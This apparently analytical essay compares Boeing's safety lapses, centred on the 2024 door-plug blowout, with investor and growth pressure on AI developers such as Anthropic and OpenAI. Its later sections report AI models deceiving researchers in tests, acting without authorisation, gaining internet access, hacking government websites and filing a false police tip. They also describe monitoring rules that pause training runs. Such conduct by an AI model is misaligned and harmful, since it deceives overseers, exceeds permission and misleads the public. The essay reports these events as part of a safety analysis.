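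The evidence is stronger for the San Bruno explosion than for the fires, and even there the original fault dates from 1956. Rate regulation also gave PG&E an incentive that Boeing didn't have, because its prices were fixed for several years and it could keep much of what it saved on upkeep as profit. PG&E's failures mostly involved old equipment that it should have inspected and replaced, whereas MCAS was a new design that Boeing's engineers had misunderstood. With a bigger maintenance budget, PG&E would probably have found the worn hook, but Boeing could have spent much more on the MAX and still let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

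## Boeing after the 2024 door-plug blowout: a before-and-after test

Boeing reorganised after the two MAX crashes, but less than five years after the second, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Since then the FAA has limited Boeing's output and a new chief executive has made further changes. These two rounds of reform offer a rough test of whether pressure for output and profit made Boeing's aircraft less safe. If it did, Boeing's work should improve when that pressure eases or oversight tightens.

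### The reforms of 2019 to 2022

In 2019 a committee of Boeing's directors spent about four months reviewing how the company designed aircraft. The board then set up a permanent safety committee, and Boeing put all its engineers under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also opened Speak Up, an online channel for confidential reports. In 2021 it created the post of chief aerospace safety officer and separated the design engineers from the office that manages authorized representatives. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which Congress had ordered after the crashes, lists these and about a dozen other changes.

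Most of the reforms concerned design and certification, where MCAS had gone wrong, but the blowout originated in the factory. The reform most relevant to the factory was a safety management system, a formal routine for finding hazards, judging their severity and checking that the remedies work. Boeing had been slow to adopt one. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected little benefit. In a 2015 legal settlement it promised to introduce a system, and it began running one in June 2021.

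By January 2024 Boeing still hadn't fully extended the system to 737 production. Investigators later asked 15 factory managers, workers and contractors about the system, and none could explain it. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing workplace injuries, which is close to the mistake BP made at Texas City.

### How the door plug came off

Airlines that fit fewer seats in a 737-9 don't need all of its exits, so a plug about the size of a door fills each unused opening. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upward and off the fittings that hold it in place. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces how one aircraft left the factory without them:

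- **1 September 2023:** Boeing records five damaged rivets beside the left plug. The repair is a job for Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the fuselage and has staff in Boeing's Renton factory.
- **6 September:** A contract mechanic working for Spirit records that the rivets have been replaced. Boeing's inspectors find only fresh paint.
- **11 September:** Spirit has argued that the damage is acceptable. Boeing disagrees and insists on new rivets.
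- **17 September:** The dispute reaches a third level of Boeing management. A note in the tracking log warns that anyone removing a part must first create a removal record.
- **18 September:** Someone opens the plug, which means taking out the bolts, but nobody creates the record.
- **19 September:** Someone on the evening shift closes the plug, when no member of the team trained to do so is on duty. A photograph sent at about 6:39 p.m. shows three places where bolts should be and aren't.
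- **20 September:** An inspector approves the rivet repair after checking the paperwork but not the aircraft. Wall panels already cover the plug.

A removal record would have required an inspection of the closed plug. Because there was no record, Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines without that inspection. The plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over many flights. On 5 January 2024 it came off at 14,830 feet, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Michigan Public (2025) reported that even one bolt would have prevented the accident. Investigators never found out who opened or closed the plug.

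The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. The instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and listed more cases where no record was needed than cases where one was. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years. They had come up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA since 2018, and employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about them between January 2019 and April 2024. Boeing began a formal risk assessment of the problem in June 2023 but had not finished it when the plug came off.

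Much of the reform after the crashes was meant to help managers learn about problems. In this case they had already learned of them through audits, regulators and the new reporting channel, but they kept responding with reminders and longer instructions. Better reporting is of limited use if nobody checks whether the response fixed the problem.

The factory was also short of experienced workers. Boeing had cut production after the crashes and lost many older workers in the pandemic. In 2022 it began hiring quickly, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. One executive estimated that over a decade the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25% and 30%. The member of the door team who usually opened plugs had about 25 years' experience and was on leave that day. Four colleagues whom the NTSB interviewed had each worked on 737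 doors for less than two years, and none had ever opened a plug. Boeing had not assessed the risks of relying on so many new workers.

The FAA had five inspectors for 737 production. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton recorded 68 alleged rule violations, but none of the records mentioned the removal instructions. The agency usually destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year problem harder to see.

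### Financial pressure and the blowout

Boeing's payouts to shareholders were still suspended when workers left out the bolts, so the payouts weren't taking money from training at the time. The company was short of cash and trying to raise output. These conditions fit the research on cash shortages better than they fit the financialization explanation, although earlier payouts had contributed to the shortage.

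The NTSB couldn't establish whether pressure on workers played a part. Several of the people it interviewed mentioned pressure, but most considered it a normal part of the job. A few feared reprisals for reporting problems. The agency planned a wider survey of Boeing's staff for October 2024, but the company's machinists began a seven-week strike about two weeks beforehand. Investigators then dropped the survey because they decided that answers collected so late wouldn't reflect conditions in the factory in September 2023.

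### What the expert panel found

The panel ordered by Congress published its findings in February 2024, seven weeks after the blowout. It began work in March 2023, so it had collected much of its evidence before the accident could influence people's answers. Its members held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven employee surveys.

The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety. Executives described a "safety journey", but many employees didn't know what the new programmes were for, and employees at every level doubted the programmes would last. Many distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to raise concerns with their own manager. But Boeing sometimes asked managers to investigate complaints from their own teams, whose pay and promotion they also decided. The panel couldn't confirm that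 Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns that employees raised in person.

Boeing had also only partly put the new structure for engineers into practice. Some authorized representatives had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to their old ones. The panel thought that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish people through salary and furlough decisions.

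Executives' pay had changed very little. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus. The long-term scheme required executives to complete a course on the safety management system, a condition they could meet without making aircraft safer.

The panel mainly studied the people who design and certify airliners, so its findings aren't direct evidence about the Renton door team. The study was largely qualitative and doesn't show how many employees held each view. But it is good evidence that a board can adopt sensible reforms without changing much about how people work. In *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*, Koenig (2024) reports Boeing's response that it had taken important steps but had "more work to do". According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's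 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone.

### The changes since the blowout

| Date | Change | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Limit of 38 MAX aircraft a month | FAA |
| March 2024 | Safety and quality to determine 60% of annual bonuses in the airliner division | Boeing |
| August 2024 | Kelly Ortberg becomes chief executive, based in Seattle | Boeing's board |
| October 2024 | Boeing raises about $24 billion by selling new shares | Boeing |
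| September 2025 | Boeing may again give some aircraft their final approval | FAA |
| October 2025 | Limit rises to 42 a month | FAA |
| December 2025 | Boeing completes its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems | Boeing |

The limit on production probably did most to change managers' incentives. A factory that can't sell more aircraft gains less by hurrying, and Boeing had to satisfy the FAA on quality before it could build more. Shareholders who wanted higher output therefore had a reason to want better work. This is roughly the reverse of the mining boom that Charles and colleagues studied, in which every extra ton made it more expensive to stop and fix a hazard.

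Ortberg, an engineer who had run the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, chose to work from Seattle, near the airliner factories. The headquarters stayed in Arlington, so his choice only partly reversed the separation between executives and factories that began when Condit moved the head office to Chicago. Its effect on safety is impossible to isolate because he arrived after the production limit was imposed and just before the strike.

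The new bonus formula gave safety and quality far more weight than the 4% the panel calculated, although the two figures cover different employees and the newer one includes quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives some reason for caution, because employees paid for good quality figures may do better work or may leave some defects unreported.

The share sale reversed a little over half of the buybacks from 2013 to early 2019. Boeing sold ordinary shares at $143 each, less than the average of $172 it had paid in the buybacks. But the sale raised money that Boeing badly needed during the strike. A company without public shareholders might have found that money harder to raise.

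Boeing had sold the main Spirit factories, in Kansas and Oklahoma, to the Canadian investment firm Onex in 2005. Boeing wanted cheaper parts and planned to concentrate on design and final assembly. Selling factories also tends to raise return on net assets. Buying Spirit back cost $4.7 billion in shares, or about $8.3 billion including debt, and Airbus took over the Spirit plants that supplied Airbus.

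The door-plug case offers some support for Boeing's purchase of Spirit. The two companies argued about five rivets for more than two weeks inside the same building, and Spirit's staff couldn't see Boeing's log of the dispute. With one owner, they might have settled it sooner. But Boeing was responsible for the missing record of the plug's removal, so owning Spirit wouldn't by itself have prevented the blowout.

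The FAA's approval of individual aircraft is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The agency took this job away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019, so the FAA itself gave the Alaska Airlines aircraft its final approval. By then, the empty bolt holes were already hidden behind a wall. The FAA also took over approvals for the 787 in 2022, and in September 2025 it began sharing the work with Boeing in alternate weeks.

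Changes to the factory's routines deal with the accident more directly. New members of the door team must now do each listed task ten times under supervision, and only people with extra training can start a removal. An aircraft can't move to the next position on the line with important work unfinished unless managers have assessed the risk and planned for it. The Alaska Airlines aircraft had kept moving while its rivet work was unfinished. Boeing and Spirit have also designed extra catches for the plug, and cords that leave removed bolts hanging in plain view.

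### Results to late 2026

By May 2026 Boeing had passed the review it needed to build 47 aircraft a month, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. But in September Ortberg said production was not yet stable at that rate, because the Renton factory couldn't make wings fast enough. Boeing delivered 41 MAX jets in August. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that the company will miss its target of 500 deliveries of the 737 in 2026 and now plans to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027.

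Boeing's delay in raising output is encouraging if managers are waiting until the factory is ready. But without enough wings, Boeing has little choice, so the delay doesn't show whether managers would accept more unfinished work if that let them build faster.

The FAA's certification of the 737-7 and 737-10 in 2026 is also a real outcome, because Boeing had to satisfy an outside body. But it is mainly evidence about the aircraft's design and provides little evidence about how carefully the factory assembles them.

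Most of the evidence on quality comes from Boeing. Ortberg said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025. Rework is the repair of mistakes that someone has noticed, so it could fall because Boeing is making fewer mistakes or because it is catching a smaller share of them. Suppose a factory makes 100 mistakes, finds 90 and misses ten. If it later finds only 54, a fall of 40%, it may be making 60 mistakes, still catching 90% of them and missing six. Or it may still be making 100 and missing 46. Fewer mistakes is the more likely explanation, given the extra inspections since 2024, but an outside count of defects in delivered aircraft would be much better evidence.

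Employee reports are ambiguous for a similar reason. Boeing said in spring 2024 that submissions to Speak Up, its employee reporting system, had risen by more than 500% from the same period a year earlier. Employees could have trusted the system more, had more to complain about, or been more attentive after a frightening accident. The history of the removal instructions shows that Boeing needs to know how many reports led to a lasting repair.

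In November 2026, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, warned against relying only on dashboards and reports. He said that difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor, and that people will keep speaking up if the company listens to them and protects them (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). This describes the problem better than "safety is our top priority" does, but it is still a statement of intent. A day earlier, the airliner division had announced that it would cut 5% of its workforce to match slower growth in output. Whether the cuts harm safety depends heavily on who leaves, since the loss of experienced workers contributed to the blowout.

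Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman and a more independent source, said in June 2025 that Ortberg had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025).

### What the recovery can show

The absence of another blowout is almost no evidence that Boeing's reforms worked. Suppose its old methods carried a 10% chance each year of a serious accident caused by bad assembly. Boeing would still have an 81% chance of going two years without one. If the reforms halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 90%. Missing bolts were rare even in 2023. Airlines inspected 169 other 737-9s after the blowout and found the bolts in place on every one.

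Boeing's better results on measures of factory work probably reflect some real improvement, but they can't show which change produced it. The FAA restricted output and added inspectors, Boeing replaced its chief executive and raised money, and the press reported faults closely. Some improvement was also likely without reform, because workers who were inexperienced in 2023 have had three more years to learn their jobs.

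Boeing's shares traded publicly throughout, so if its work has improved, that weakens any claim that shareholders make safe manufacturing impossible. It doesn't show that Boeing would have improved without a regulator controlling its output. The failure of the earlier reforms suggests that new committees and reporting lines aren't enough, although Boeing hadn't finished those reforms when the plug came off.

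Boeing's planned increase from 47 aircraft a month to 52 will be a harder test. The company was attempting the same increase in June 2018, when Ed Pierson asked it to stop the line and managers kept it running. If unfinished work builds up again in 2027, managers' response will be better evidence of change than anything Boeing has published so far.

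## Financial pressure on AI developers: growth expectations instead of cost cutting

In the 2010s Boeing earned more cash than its managers chose to invest, and they gave the surplus to shareholders. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, commit both investors' money and revenue they haven't yet earned to computing power. If financial pressure makes their products less safe, it will probably be because they need to grow, not because they want to cut costs.

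### Which developers have public shareholders

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta have been publicly listed for years and earn most of their money from other businesses, such as advertising and software. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June.

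Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it sold another $26 billion of shares privately.

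In June 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. It said it might wait to list because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By late October, the technology analyst Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that people now expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

### Anthropic's accounts beside Boeing's

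Anthropic's quarterly revenue in this table comes from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which quotes the amended prospectus. Anthropic's cash balance and the money it raised in the first half come from Parekh, and its nine-month cash flow comes from the research firm Sacra.

| | Boeing, 2013 to 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up 17% in five years, to $101 billion | $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 12 times the figure a year earlier |
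| Operating cash flow | $15.3 billion in 2018 | $6.6 billion in the first nine months |
| Cash and short-term investments | $8.6 billion at the end of 2018 | $131.7 billion at the end of June |
| New financing | Debt up $4.2 billion in five years | $110.8 billion in the first half, and about $107 billion in November |
| Payout | $60.5 billion, including early 2019 | No dividends planned |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflected the rise in the notes' value as the company became more valuable. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of how the business performed.

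Buybacks are unlikely to cause harm at a company in this position, since it would be buying back shares while selling new ones. Even Alphabet, which has spent tens of billions of dollars a year on buybacks, now needs outside money. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Investors' expectations are a more likely source of pressure. Two days before the listing, Anthropic still expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). It sold them for $83. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion.

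Anthropic has a growth valuation, meaning that its share price rests mainly on expected future growth, not present profit. The average price Boeing paid for its own shares in 2018 valued the company at about $200 billion, or 15 times its free cash flow. If investors eventually value Anthropic at the same multiple, it will need free cash flow of about $117 billion a year just to justify its first-day closing price. It generated $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $7 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). For investors to also earn 10% a year for five years, annual free cash flow would have to reach about $188 billion.

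Boeing's managers could keep shareholders happy with steady deliveries and a rising dividend, but Anthropic's managers have to build a business many times larger than the current one. They might manage it, since Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year.

### Bills that depend on growth

By November, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. It will pay this over roughly two decades. The total equals about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

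Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts early. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can withdraw with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). However, Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion of that, or 70%. Its cash, its credit line and the money from the listing come to roughly $250 billion, so it will have to earn or raise the rest.

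Fixed costs make a delay more expensive. Suppose a developer has ordered $100 billion of computing for next year, has $30 billion of other costs and expects revenue of $150 billion, for a profit of $20 billion. If testers find a problem in its main new model that delays the release, revenue might be 20% lower than planned. The developer would still make $10 billion if it could cut its computing bill by the same 20%, but would lose $10 billion if it had to pay the whole bill.

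Boeing put itself in a similar position when it announced, before the FAA had agreed, that pilots wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX. An AI developer that orders computing capacity years ahead is also relying on answers to safety questions that it doesn't have yet, because it doesn't know how long its future models will take to test. However, Anthropic has a large financial reserve and could afford a bad year.

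Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The blogger Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate that news of the slower quarter lowered the company's expected value by about 4% (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That is equivalent to $70 billion at the company's first-day closing price.

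### What might give way

The most obvious pressure is on release dates. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, each month of delay would cost the company about $565 million in revenue, based on third-quarter sales. Boeing stood to lose at most $391 million on its entire contract with Southwest if the FAA required simulator training. A developer that finishes training a model late can meet its release date only by shortening testing.

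Safety work could also lose computing power. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and it bought about half of that at short notice and at high prices. Moving 1% of this capacity from safety research to paying customers would free about $99 million of computing a quarter. The total bill would stay the same, so investors would see higher sales but no sign of the cut to safety research. A company can also move good researchers from safety to products without changing its headcount.

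Stein's model predicts hidden cuts of this kind, but fewer at start-ups, because investors care less about their current earnings. This probably gives AI developers little protection. Investors in a fast-growing company watch its sales instead, so managers have much the same reason to make hidden cuts that raise sales.

Growth can also conflict with enforcing a company's own rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On nine months of revenue, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. To its credit, Anthropic looked for these customers and told investors about them. But a company struggling to meet a sales forecast has a reason to search less thoroughly for customers who break its rules.

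None of this is evidence that any developer has shortened its tests to please investors. These are the places to look.

### When the share price is too high

Jensen wanted companies to maximise their value, but he thought a share price could be dangerously high. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), he defined shares as overvalued when the company can't, except by luck, perform well enough to justify their price. Managers must then either disappoint investors now or try to delay the disappointment. Jensen compared overvaluation to heroin because it feels wonderful at first and is very painful to give up. Managers who delay the disappointment may start with optimistic accounting, then make expensive acquisitions or risky investments, and some eventually commit fraud. His main example was Enron, an energy company he guessed was worth about $30 billion when the stock market valued it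 at $70 billion.

An example shows why such managers gamble. Suppose a company's share price assumes a future profit of $100 billion. A careful plan will earn $60 billion. A reckless plan has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion and an 80% chance of earning $40 billion, so on average it earns only $52 billion. The careful plan is better for the owners, but it is certain to disappoint investors, and a manager who can't bear that will choose the reckless one.

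Jensen thought the usual remedies don't work well against this problem. Nobody can profitably buy an overvalued company to fix it, and paying managers in shares gives them more reason to keep the price up. He wanted managers and boards to tell investors when the share price was too high.

Jensen was writing about the destruction of shareholders' money, not about unsafe products, but his argument extends easily to AI safety because releasing a model early is a gamble that might help a company meet its growth forecast. It is much harder to say whether the argument applies to Anthropic, since nobody knows what the company is worth. On its first day of trading, its market value fell by about $260 billion between the first trade and the close. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that the investment bank Needham still set a target price of $150 that day.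 Higher targets make the problem Jensen described more likely.

Outside shareholders can't remove Anthropic's managers as activists did at Canadian Pacific, because the founders and a trust control most of the votes. A falling share price would still make it harder for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

### Staff after a listing

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied how listing affects a company's research by comparing US companies that filed to go public and did so with others that filed and then withdrew. Comparing listed companies with private ones in general would be misleading, because companies may choose to list just after their best work. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in the two months after they file. Such falls have little to do with the quality of any one company's research, so whether a company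 that filed went on to list was partly random.

Companies that listed produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but other inventors cited the listed companies' new patents about 40% less often. Skilled inventors left, and the inventors who stayed did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, so listing weakened their own research and also changed how they innovated.

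Patents don't measure safety, and a company could lose inventors without losing safety staff. But employees who have just become rich can afford to leave, and Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Many joined because of the company's safety mission, and Anthropic told investors that some may leave if they think it has neglected that mission. Nine days after the listing, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a split between the company and some of its old allies in the AI safety movement.

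Losing experienced safety researchers could matter as much as any cut in computing resources. Boeing's factory in 2023 had plenty of written instructions, but the person who usually opened door plugs was on leave.

### The same pressures without a listing

Private developers already answer to investors. In November 2023, when OpenAI was private, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode showed that a board can struggle to overrule private investors and staff who own shares, although the dispute was not simply about safety.

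Customers can also put pressure on a private company. In February 2026, nine months before Anthropic listed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost business but kept its limits, so pressure doesn't always succeed. However, its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half of its sales go through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

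Shavell's problem also doesn't depend on whether a company is listed. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Boeing had enough money to pay for the harm from the MAX crashes, but an AI developer might not have enough to pay for the harm from such an accident.

Listing also has advantages. It brought Anthropic about $107 billion, and the studies of workplace injuries suggest that companies with spare cash are safer. It also forced the company to publish its results, its contracts and a list of known risks. This disclosure is limited because securities law exists to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains far less about risks to everyone else.

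The fall in injuries that Cohn and colleagues found after private-equity buyouts is still the best evidence that being publicly listed itself affects safety. But the companies they studied were ordinary firms with quarterly profits to protect. A private AI developer that expects to list within a year already has to impress stock-market investors.

### The race with Airbus as a closer parallel

Few writers have compared AI developers directly with Boeing, but several have raised a similar worry about Anthropic. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, recalls when AI companies did research without having to think about Wall Street analysts.

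A comparison with Boeing should probably start with the Airbus A320neo rather than with Boeing's buybacks. The timing of the MAX launch and the programme's internal documents show pressure from Airbus more clearly than pressure to protect payouts. AI developers have no payouts to protect, but they have several rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to those rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down alone.

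An airline that buys Airbus jets will fly them for decades, so in 2011 Boeing risked losing American Airlines as a customer for a generation. A business, by contrast, can switch AI models in days and switch back just as easily, so a developer that holds back a model for a month may suffer less lasting harm than Boeing would have. But the developer faces that choice with every release, several times a year, whereas Boeing launched one new version of the 737 in a decade.

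Pressure from investors is also harder to separate from pressure from rivals in AI. At Boeing the two sometimes conflicted, but at an AI developer both encourage managers to release better models sooner, and a high share price helps pay for the computing the company needs to compete. OpenAI is the closest thing to a control, since it has the same rivals but no public shareholders. But by early December 2026 Anthropic had been public for only 16 days, and OpenAI may also go public within a year or so, which may leave little time to compare them.

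## Safety decisions and outside checks at AI developers

Investors and rivals give AI developers reasons to hurry, but a company can resist that pressure. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up some speed, and probably some revenue, for safety. Both had also weakened earlier safety promises, and neither handled every warning sign well.

### Models that developers held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Observers expected a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding the model back. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but it also did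 things nobody had authorised, and in internal tests it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI also paused training twice. It disclosed the first pause, which lasted two weeks, in August. The second, from 20 September to 1 October, came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI seems to have been able to afford these decisions. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a better model. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new product.

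Monitoring is probably the lasting cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed during development. A developer that spent $5 billion a quarter on developing models would need another $1 billion a quarter. Boeing wouldn't accept simulator training even though it had much less at stake in its Southwest contract.

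One of OpenAI's new rules also reverses the burden of proof that Ed Pierson faced at Boeing, where he had to persuade managers to stop the production line. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in a training run. Staff must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

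Anthropic's clearest act of restraint was withholding its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April 2026 because it judged the model too good at hacking. It gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to find weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the quarter that included most of this delay, though it might have grown faster without the delay.

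Neither company acted purely out of caution. OpenAI's models had already entered government websites without permission, and the company announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. Restraint is easier to explain when a company is under that much scrutiny.

### Weaker promises and missed warnings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on models with dangerous abilities. The first version, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version allows it to release a model with "High" capabilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which leaves more to judgement. The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and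 believes that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

Anthropic made a similar change. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy of delaying development mainly if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would end up ahead.

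That argument may be right, and a company that openly changes a promise is more honest than one that quietly breaks it. But the change removes the promise when rivals are close behind, which is when it would be hardest to keep. Both companies were private at the time, so either change can be explained without pressure from public shareholders.

Some developers have also shortened their testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that outside testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That could be true, just as Boeing could assemble a 737 in fewer shifts without doing worse work, but an outsider can't tell from the number of days whether the testing was as thorough.

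The closest parallel to Pierson's warning also comes from OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Several researchers resigned that summer and autumn. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Researchers who leave are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, as with the Boeing employees who contacted Congress.

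Staff who have stayed are worried too. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Boeing's engineers, by contrast, mostly reported pressure in confidential surveys.

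At Anthropic the problem was slow detection. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. Anthropic apparently didn't yet know about the tip. Nothing published suggests that it saved money by being slow, but its failure to notice the tip weakens the claim that a pause was unnecessary.

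### Do listed developers behave worse?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade developers' safety practices. This table lists the grades from its December 2025 index, highest first.

| Developer | Grade | Shares publicly traded at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | No |
| OpenAI | C+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes, through Alphabet |
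| xAI | D | No |
| Zhipu | D | No |
| Meta | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | No |
| Alibaba | D− | Yes |

The three listed developers ranked third, sixth and eighth out of eight, slightly worse than average. If listing made no difference, a combined ranking at least this bad would still occur about one time in five, since 11 of the 56 ways to pick three developers from eight produce one.

The groups also differ in other ways. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba earn most of their money from other businesses, while Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly out of concern for safety. The index rewards developers for publishing their policies, which isn't the same as following them. Comparing one company before and after it lists would be more useful, but Anthropic hasn't been public long enough.

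Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to think that a listing would affect the company's safety decisions. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told Fortune 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of the work needed on safety. Basu reports that OpenAI wanted to wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", while seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Like public shareholders, those investors will want growth. Safety is also a more flattering reason for a delay than most.

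### The checks around aircraft and AI models

Outsiders have far more power over an American planemaker than over an American AI developer.

| Check | Airliners | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The FAA must certify the design | No general federal requirement |
| Accident investigation | The NTSB investigates independently | Developers mostly investigate their own incidents |
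| Mandatory reporting | Manufacturers must report certain defects, normally within 24 hours | California requires reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Long established | Largely untested in court |
| Service experience | Years of flights with nearly the same design | New models every few months |
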